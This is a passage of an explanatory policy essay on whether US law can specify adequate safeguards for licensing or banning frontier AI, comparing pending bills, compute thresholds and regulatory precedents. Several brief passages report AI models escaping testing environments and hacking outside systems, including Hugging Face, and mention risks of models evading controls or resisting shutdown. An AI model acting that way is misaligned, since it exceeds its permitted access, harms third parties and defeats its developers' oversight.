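# Licensing or banning frontier AI: whether adequate safeguards can be specified

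## The proposals to license or ban frontier AI, and what each must specify

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. No US federal law requires a developer to evaluate the risks of such a model before releasing it. Several bills in Congress would change that, as would the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, on 4 December 2026. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. These state laws require developers to document and disclose information, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

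The proposals that go further are of two kinds. A conditional permission regime, also known as licensing or a permit system, lets a company proceed only after it has shown that it meets stated conditions. For AI, the conditions are safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to keep a system from causing serious harm. A prohibition forbids the activity whatever safeguards the company offers, either permanently or until someone meets an exit condition.

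Governments have long used licences and bans for products such as medicines, cars and chemicals. With frontier AI, legislators would have to specify which safeguards are enough while the developers themselves are unsure. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said after a White House meeting in September 2026 that ways of addressing the technology's "very real risks" were "still under discussion" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

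### The five steps of a permit

Steam boiler regulation is a simple example. The trigger is a set pressure, and the rule covers every vessel above it. The standard is how strong the shell must be. The proof is the result of a test in which the owner fills the boiler with cold water and pumps it past its working pressure in front of an inspector. The decision is whether the inspector grants a certificate. If certified boilers begin to burst, the authority makes a correction by withdrawing certificates and rewriting the rule.

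The FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed public outline of these steps for AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the bill in the House. It dates from 23 July 2026 and is in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July version is still a useful example because her *Section-by-Section Summary* explains it clause by clause.

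The trigger is a compute threshold, met when training uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and developers that earn and spend more have heavier duties. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the summary defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Few people would object to that definition, but it gives no unit for benefits or risk and no method for weighing one against the other.

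The largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's safety practices. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. Congress's auditor would report each year on whether verifiers were staying independent of the AI industry, apparently to guard against the risk that they would favour the developers who pay them.

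The July bill does not require a licence at the decision step. A developer could release a model without anyone's approval, and the Commerce Secretary could intervene only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June did not require a licence either. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release.

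Finally, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would be responsible for corrections. The Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds by rule and would write the criteria for when a developer has substantially changed a model. Trahan's summary doesn't mention a power to lower the thresholds, so Congress would have to act again if smaller models turned out to be dangerous.

### The four parts of a prohibition

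A ban also needs detailed terms, even though it looks simpler than a licence. When the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, the law needed a boundary (how much lead makes petrol "leaded"), exemptions (aircraft and racing cars could go on using it) and enforcement (penalties and people to sample the fuel). It needed no exit condition, since nobody expected lead to become harmless.

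Most proposals to ban AI need an exit condition. The best-known one comes from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. Its signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Legislators could pass such a ban without specifying adequate safeguards, but they would have to specify them when somebody asked to lift it.

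Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* objected in the headline of its November 2026 article on the bill that such a ban would criminalise today's AI. If the list of traits is that broad, the bill bans far more than its title suggests, but a much narrower list might let through the systems the bill is meant to stop.

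### From the 2023 licensing proposals to the GPT-5.6 release

Licensing entered the American debate in 2023, partly through industry's efforts. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and revoke licences when necessary. Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models the same month. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for such models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework that included a licensing scheme run by an independent body. Critics replied that licences would entrench the companies asking for them and shut out small firms and open-source developers. Congress enacted none of these proposals, and by May 2025 Altman was telling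 senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again that September with a bill that would bar developers from putting an advanced system on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the testing, including deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses. The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), gives its purpose as providing Congress with the data and lessons it would need for federal oversight. The department would therefore have been applying safety criteria while still gathering evidence for what those criteria should be.

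In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, welcomed the bill's requirement that the department send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The options for that oversight include licensing, certification and even nationalisation.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. OpenAI published its own federal blueprint the next day. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance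 of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the blueprint as a plan to write the recent state laws into federal law, bar the states from adding to them, strengthen the Commerce Department's testing centre, and prepare the country for attacks.

The events that followed still looked much like licensing. When OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 models, the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and Altman said publicly that this had replaced the open launch the company had planned. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the episode formalised a practice of government approval. If it did, the practice has only the decision step of licensing, since no statute said which models needed approval or what a developer had to show to get it.

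### What was on the table in early December 2026

None of the federal proposals is law. Three bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave states free to pass stronger laws. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*.

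| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised bill |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
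| Federal requirement | Approval before release | Models must meet government-set safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licence, because a developer could not release a model if the regulator did not respond. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect put the administration's existing practice into law. Schiff's office presents it as part of a larger safety package, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

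The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what happens inside companies. Evaluators would test models both before developers used them internally and before they sold them, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier AI (CAISI until 2026), limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. On that reading, the bill would create a permit system in which the regulator could choose when to impose a ban. The text is not final. When the sponsors released their outline on 19 November, Beyer said they were still seeking input from experts (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,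 2026).

The Future of Life Institute openly combines licensing with a ban. Its proposal calls for independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a covered system, and for an outright ban on the most dangerous systems. It must therefore specify which systems are eligible for testing and which are banned, a distinction that a plain licence doesn't need.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which *Politico* obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long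 as the fee did not depend on the findings. Anthropic called these "sensible policies". In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already is. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

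The only arrangement in operation is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company, xAI, agreed with the White House on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It covers internal controls on what models can do, staff with the power to apply those controls, outside audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it.

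The accord had no deadlines until December. Each company has now promised to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

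### Who wants a licence, who wants a ban, and who wants neither

People who favour licensing want the burden of proof to fall on the developer. Maloy argues that companies should "show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites the history of social media, which he thinks turned out badly because Congress left it to regulate itself.

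Supporters of a ban doubt that any developer could supply the proof. MIRI holds that nobody knows how to keep control of an AI far more capable than people. A licence for such a system would therefore certify something that neither the applicant nor the examiner understood, and a single mistake might be irreversible.

Trump rejects both, along with federal AI legislation generally. He praises the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch bad actors. He told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into these models because they are so complex, and he concludes that the government should leave the developers alone. MIRI has a similar doubt that an examiner can see enough of a model to judge it, but concludes that the government should stop the developers. House Speaker Mike Johnson is worried about speed, and said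 that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball.

Many people fall between these camps. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Rep. George Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to the statement. The bill would have CAISSI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown built first, and left open whether a permit or a ban should put them to use.

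### Three things a rule-maker may not know

All these disagreements stem from specification uncertainty, which means not knowing which harm to guard against, which safeguard would prevent it, or how to tell whether the safeguard works. A rule-maker regulating boilers knows all three. The harm is bursting, a stronger shell prevents it, and the water test shows whether the shell is strong enough.

AI bills have dealt with uncertainty about which harms to guard against by listing them. The July FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Anthropic's draft has nearly the same thresholds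 and a shorter list. An intrusion that cost its victim a few million dollars would fall far below both thresholds, though the July bill would still require a developer to report losing control of its model. A slow harm spread over thousands of small incidents would not count as catastrophic, however large the total.

Uncertainty about the safeguard arises when the harm is clear but the right remedy is not. Several measures might prevent the harm, but any of them would be wasted if the harm came about in some other way. The White House accord is an example. Its signatories agreed that models should not hack into other people's systems, and they must have minimum standards in place by a set date, but each company will decide for itself what those standards contain.

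Uncertainty about measurement affects the "acceptable levels" standard in the July FRONTIER Act, which depends on whether a model would refuse dangerous requests that testers did not think of and whether it would behave the same way outside testing. An AI developer can show that a model refused every dangerous request in a test, but that result does not settle either question. Similarly, the test button on many smoke alarms shows that the battery and horn work but does not show much about whether the sensor would detect smoke.

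### Design mandates, performance standards and management-based rules

A permit system settles when a developer needs permission, but leaves open what form the standard should take. The usual guide to that choice is *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), an article by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, which drew on food safety, industrial accidents and pollution. It compares three kinds of rule, which hotel fire safety can illustrate. A design mandate, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation, names the equipment or method, such as a sprinkler in every room. A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the means open. For example, a wall must hold back fire for an hour, whatever it is made of. A management-based rule requires the hotel to study its own fire risks, write a plan and follow it.

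In their account, the kind of rule that suits an industry depends on how similar the regulated firms are and whether the regulator can measure the result. Where firms are similar, the regulator can mandate one design for all of them and easily inspect for compliance. Where the regulator can measure the result, a performance standard works even for firms that differ, because each can choose how to meet it. Management-based rules are for the remaining industries, where firms differ and nobody can readily measure the result.

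Frontier AI fits the second condition badly. The harms that legislators fear most are rare or have never happened, so a regulator cannot measure them directly and must use a surrogate, something easy to measure that stands in for them. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. The developers are few and train broadly similar kinds of model, which ought to favour a design mandate. But a mandate also requires a design that is known to work, and methods change so fast that the right design for one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

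By this reasoning, AI belongs under management-based rules, and much of the existing drafting takes that approach. The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework covering their risk thresholds, model security and incident response, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue. The SAFE AI draft would go further by requiring every model to meet a safety standard, which is a performance standard if it states a result, and by specifying a level of human oversight, which comes close to a design mandate. To write either requirement well, CAISSI would need to know things about these systems that their developers are still trying to find out.

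## Deciding which AI systems a rule covers

Under either a permit system or a ban, an official has to be able to tell whether the rule applies to a planned training run or a finished model. If the rule covers too much, regulators waste their time on harmless systems, or a ban outlaws them. If it covers too little, a dangerous system never comes before the regulator, however good the rest of the law is.

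Legislators have decided which AI systems a rule covers in four ways: by the amount of computation used to train a model, by what the model can do in tests, by the size of the developer, and by a list of traits.

### Counting training operations

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a developer can estimate the total before starting. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, follows a rule of thumb:

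operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, the total exceeds 10²⁶ only if the law counts this later stage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does count it, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The July version of the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording.

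| Rule | Operations | What applies above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with extra duties for its developer |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, heavier for large companies |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | 10²⁶ | Duties that grow with the developer's revenue and AI spending |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | 10²² | Approval and monitoring of the training run |
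| MIRI's proposed agreement | 10²⁴ | A ban on the training run |

MIRI's proposed ban starts at a hundredth of the American figure. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and that setting the threshold too high could do immense damage. They also expect training methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained at the threshold would by then be more capable than one trained there today.

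MIRI's cautious limit would prohibit training some models that already exist. By MIRI's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. A company that trained either model afresh would break MIRI's ban, even though it would use at most a twentieth of the computation set by the American thresholds.

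A compute threshold is attractive because a developer knows before training whether it will cross the line, which leaves little to dispute afterwards. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says SB 53's definition of a frontier model could be improved, but credits its compute and revenue thresholds with giving the law a clear and narrow scope.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

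Compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than the American line of 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figures include training after pretraining.

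On those numbers, a 10²⁶ threshold would miss some of the most capable models of the year. It would probably still cover Anthropic, since according to one reply to the LessWrong post, the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more. But a covered company's models below 10²⁶ could still be exempt, because the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to each of its "frontier" models, and those models don't qualify. A company that built only efficient models could stay outside the Act. A regulator would also have difficulty detecting an undercount from outside the company if public estimates have been as far off as Kaplan indicates.

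When SB 53 was new, the law firm Orrick warned of the opposite problem, that faster chips and heavier investment could push more and more models over the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act reflects the same expectation. It allows the official to raise the threshold but not lower it, and requires a review every two years of whether an increase is warranted. Yet the same clause requires the official to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances made smaller training runs dangerous, the official could not comply, because that would mean lowering the threshold.

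A worked example gives an idea of the speed. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put gains in training efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years:

| Time from now | Operations for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 year 3 months | about 10²⁵, the EU line |
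| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years 7 months | about 10²⁴, MIRI's ban |

These estimates are indirect. The research group Epoch AI compares the trend in model capabilities with data on training compute, and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. Ho and other colleagues estimated earlier, in 2024, that the compute needed for a given performance was halving about every eight months, or falling a little under threefold a year. At that pace, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take about four years and five months, still well within the life of a typical statute.

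A 10²⁶ line may well continue to cover the newest of the largest models, because developers are also spending more on them. The models that fall below the line would have the capabilities of a few years earlier. For some harms that would be acceptable, because defences improve in the meantime. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. MIRI's lower line would also cover less over time, which is why its agreement would restrict research into training methods as well.

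In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how poorly a model predicts text. A lower loss generally means a stronger model, whether the gain came from more compute or a better method, so a limit on loss would not become outdated the way a compute threshold does. Kaplan welcomed the idea as a way for companies to pace themselves but listed drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a limit based on loss alone could miss a model that picked up dangerous skills there.

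### Testing what a model can do

Regulating what a model can do seems more sensible than regulating the compute used to train it. For example, a rule could cover any model that can break into a defended computer network, however little compute it took to train. Gains in efficiency would not make such a rule obsolete.

A rule that depends on test results may take effect too late. A developer can test a model only once it exists, and by then someone may steal it, staff may be using it, or it may do harm during the test. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. If OpenAI's duties had depended on a test showing that its models could hack, those duties might not have begun until the break-in. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI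 safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen it.

Regulators could reduce the delay by requiring tests during training as well as after it. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, called for new evaluations at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods. Regulators would still have to decide who must run the tests. Testing every model a student trains is impractical, so a capability trigger needs a cruder trigger to select which models to test. A capability trigger also works only if the tests are valid, which is a difficulty for any performance standard.

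### Regulating by the size of the developer

Revenue and spending are easier to audit than capability. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to "large frontier developers". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines these as developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The July FRONTIER Act has two tiers, both measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers must hire an independent verification organisation.

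Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a good argument for basing coverage on the company in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Many of the risks come from how a developer runs its research, secures its files and uses its own models internally, and a rule attached to one model at release can miss all of that. A threshold based on company size also spares start-ups the cost of compliance.

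But a developer must meet both of the July bill's tests, and a research company can spend heavily before it has any revenue. When Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company following that plan could spend billions of dollars on training without counting as "large", because it would have no revenue. Efficiency gains also weaken a spending threshold. With a sixfold gain each year and constant computing prices, a $100 million training run would cost under $3 million after two years.

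California may soon drop the size limit for its most basic AI rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. The state would then have to write standards that a three-person firm can meet and that are still meaningful for OpenAI.

### Bans that list traits or forbid an outcome

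The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a system's characteristics to decide whether it is covered. The sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The October 2025 open letter set a much higher bar that spanned essentially every mental task. Frontier models already do expert work in mathematics and programming, and a prosecutor could argue that those fields and a few others count as "a broad range" under the Act.

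The "precursor" traits are open to the same complaint, which *Reason* made when it wrote that the bill would criminalise today's AI. According to the sponsors' summary, a new federal agency would have to ensure that dangerous capabilities are removed, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Models broke into outside systems several times in 2026, so a ban on any system capable of an unauthorised attack would plausibly cover models now on sale.

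The sponsors can reasonably answer that a precursor is supposed to show up early. A list that no existing system matched might give no warning until very late. A broad list of warning signs is a sensible way to choose which systems an inspector should examine, but that breadth is hard to defend when the list defines a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The Act would also ban AI capable of planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity. This ban has a different weakness: it describes an outcome without specifying which act breaks the law. At every stage of training, a developer's lawyers could argue that the system was not yet capable of this. Prosecutors would struggle to prove otherwise until the disempowerment had happened, when prosecution would do little good. Forest managers deal with a similar problem by banning campfires in dry weather, since rangers can see a campfire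 before it causes a wildfire.

American courts might also object to a ban on AI that could disempower humanity. Under the Constitution, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or to say how much was too much. It would be harder for judges to estimate whether an AI system could disempower humanity.

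Outcome language is still useful because it would cover a company that reached superintelligence by a route the drafters hadn't anticipated. Some tax codes similarly back up their detailed rules with a general rule against avoidance. But outcome language works better as a supplement than as the main boundary. MIRI fears the same outcome as the bill's sponsors, yet its agreement bans training runs of a stated size, which inspectors can look for before that outcome occurs.

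Some drafters have focused on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. An inspector could observe this activity as it happens. California's recommendations include a power to cap it, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act adds it as a new category of catastrophic risk. The words "without human input" will need careful drafting, because a company could keep one employee to approve each step and claim that its research wasn't automated.

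### How cars became light trucks

American fuel-economy law shows what companies can do with a boundary like that. In 1975, Congress required each manufacturer's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985. It let the Department of Transportation set the standards for other light vehicles, and the department made them easier for "light trucks". Farmers and builders needed vehicles that could haul loads, and few other people drove them. From 1996 to 2004, the standard was 20.7 miles per gallon for light trucks and 27.5 for cars.

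The department couldn't ask each buyer what the vehicle was for, so its definition relied on physical features. A vehicle could qualify as a light truck if it had an open cargo bed, rear seats that could be removed to leave a flat floor, or four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance. Manufacturers designed vehicles to meet this definition. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback launched in 2000, counted as a light truck because its rear seats were removable. In 2004 Subaru adjusted the Outback, including the sedan, to meet the ground-clearance test.

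Light trucks made up about a fifth of new light vehicles in 1975 and about half by the early 2000s. The loophole contributed to this growth, but petrol was also cheap in the 1990s, many buyers liked the extra room, and a 25% tariff on imports made trucks especially profitable for American manufacturers. Whenever a family replaced a station wagon with a sport utility vehicle, the new vehicle fell under the easier standard. Regulators later tightened the definition, reclassifying about 1.4 million two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles as cars for the 2011 model year, 36 years after Congress passed the law.

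An AI developer could make an adjustment like the Outback's by trimming a planned run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to 9 × 10²⁵. It could also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The July FRONTIER Act counts a model's own training and later modifications, but its definition does not mention the operations that went into the larger model. The AI case is worse in one respect, because a regulator would not know how dangerous models below a compute threshold were unless somebody tested them anyway. Manufacturers had to measure the fuel economy of their light trucks, so officials always knew roughly how much extra petrol was burned because of the loophole.

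### Boundaries that can move

The EU AI Act deals with some of these problems by treating its compute threshold as a presumption. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve. This leaves developers less certain about which models the rules cover, and the Commission still has to identify the models below the threshold that should be designated.

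California's procedure is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives the first deadline as 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to act on the recommendation. To keep pace with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, the legislature would have to divide the threshold by six every year.

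A statute could set out that schedule, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 2.8 × 10²⁴ over two years. The threshold would then be below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and more developers would be able to cross it as training became cheaper. A licensing office built to examine half a dozen companies might have hundreds of applicants, most with models that were at the frontier only a few years before.

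## Rules that name the safeguard to be used

A law that defines which AI systems it covers must also state what their developers have to do. The most direct way is a design mandate, such as the rule requiring a sprinkler in every hotel room. To enforce that rule, an inspector only has to look at the ceilings and test a valve. She doesn't have to estimate how likely a fire is or how many guests it would kill, because the people who wrote the rule already decided that sprinklers are worth having.

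Rules that name a safeguard are hard to revise. If a rule requires hotels to fit sprinklers and somebody invents a better way to stop fires, hotels must keep fitting sprinklers until the authority amends the rule. A US federal agency usually has to publish a proposal, answer comments on it and then defend the new rule in court. Companies that make the old equipment, or have just paid for it, may fight the change.

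### Toxic air pollution before and after 1990

The best case for naming safeguards comes from section 112 of the US Clean Air Act. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one enough to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". Over the next 20 years the agency listed eight pollutants and issued limits for seven, and those limits covered only some of the sources, as Garrett and Winner recount in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (1992).

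One reason was that few people thought the problem was large until 1989, when the government published the first national inventory of toxic releases. The law also depended on a number that toxicologists could not supply. For most carcinogens, EPA had found no dose at which the risk fell to zero. Some environmental groups concluded that the only safe limit was zero emissions, which would have closed many major industries. In 1987 a federal court ruled that EPA did not have to set limits at zero. The agency first had to decide what level was safe without considering cost, and could then weigh cost and feasibility in setting the extra margin of safety.

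EPA then had to define "safe" for benzene. Its proposed limits on the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and it also considered a cap of one cancer death a year in total. It modeled the individual risk by assuming that someone stood beside the factory 24 hours a day for 70 years. EPA eventually chose to weigh all the evidence, with 1 in 10,000 as a rough guide, and the argument continued in Congress. *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards* (McCubbin, 2006) reports that Steve Symms, an Idaho Republican, complained that the health risks were "so vague and ill-defined" that writing a scientifically sound standard took an extraordinary amount of time.

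In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to base its minimum standards on what the cleanest plants were already achieving. For existing plants, the minimum, or "floor", is the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants in the industry. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.

Suppose an industry has 50 plants. The best 12% are six plants, which emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. The floor is their average, 3 grams. EPA can calculate it without knowing how many cancers 3 grams would cause. It needs only the industry's emission figures, which its staff can collect, and the six plants are proof that the limit is achievable.

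A plant may meet these limits however it likes, as EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards for Major Sources of Toxic Air Pollutants* explains, so they are not pure design mandates. But every floor is based on equipment and working practices already in use. Where measuring emissions isn't feasible, the law lets EPA require specific equipment or practices, and EPA may then accept a substitute if the plant shows that it works at least as well.

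EPA finished the standards after Congress's ten-year deadline. By 2004 it had issued 96 standards covering 174 categories of industrial source, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2007). The agency projects in *Reducing Emissions of Hazardous Air Pollutants* that the standards will cut emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year when fully in force. Total emissions of the listed pollutants roughly halved between the early 1990s and 2011, although cleaner vehicles account for part of that decline.

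Congress kept the old health test as a second stage. Within eight years of setting each standard, EPA must estimate the remaining risk and tighten the limit if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety. This "residual risk" review was for industries in which even the best plants were too dirty. Putting the health test second let companies make the reductions they already knew how to make while scientists still debated safe doses.

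The reviews have been slow. EPA finished the last of the 96 standards in 2004, so all the first reviews were due by 2012. The status table in EPA's *Risk and Technology Review* lists more than 20 that the agency completed in 2020.

Congress had already made a similar change for water. Before 1972, states were supposed to work out how much pollution each river could safely take. To act against a factory, a regulator had to prove that its discharge had pushed the river over its limit. Legislators complained that $2 million had been spent trying to show that one industry's waste would harm the water and its oysters. The 1972 law tied each industry's limits to the best control technology available. Congress kept a health-based test for toxic water pollutants, but five years later EPA had proposed only nine such standards and completed none, so Congress moved those pollutants to technology-based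 limits too.

Wagner, in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, argues that such rules are easy to issue and enforce, treat competitors evenly, and oblige companies to do their best when health is at stake. Economists and some lawyers object that uniform rules require spending where the benefit is small. McCubbin adds that EPA still had to make judgements about risk. When it decided to go beyond the floor for large chromium-plating plants, for example, it justified the high cost partly by noting that chromium was 1,500 times as toxic as benzene. That judgement is still much easier than finding a safe dose, because EPA only had to know roughly how much more toxic one poison was than the other.

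### The seat-belt interlock

Seat belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45%, yet in the early 1970s only 12 to 15% of Americans wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wanted air bags instead, but air bags were not ready. As a stopgap, it required new cars from August 1973 to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

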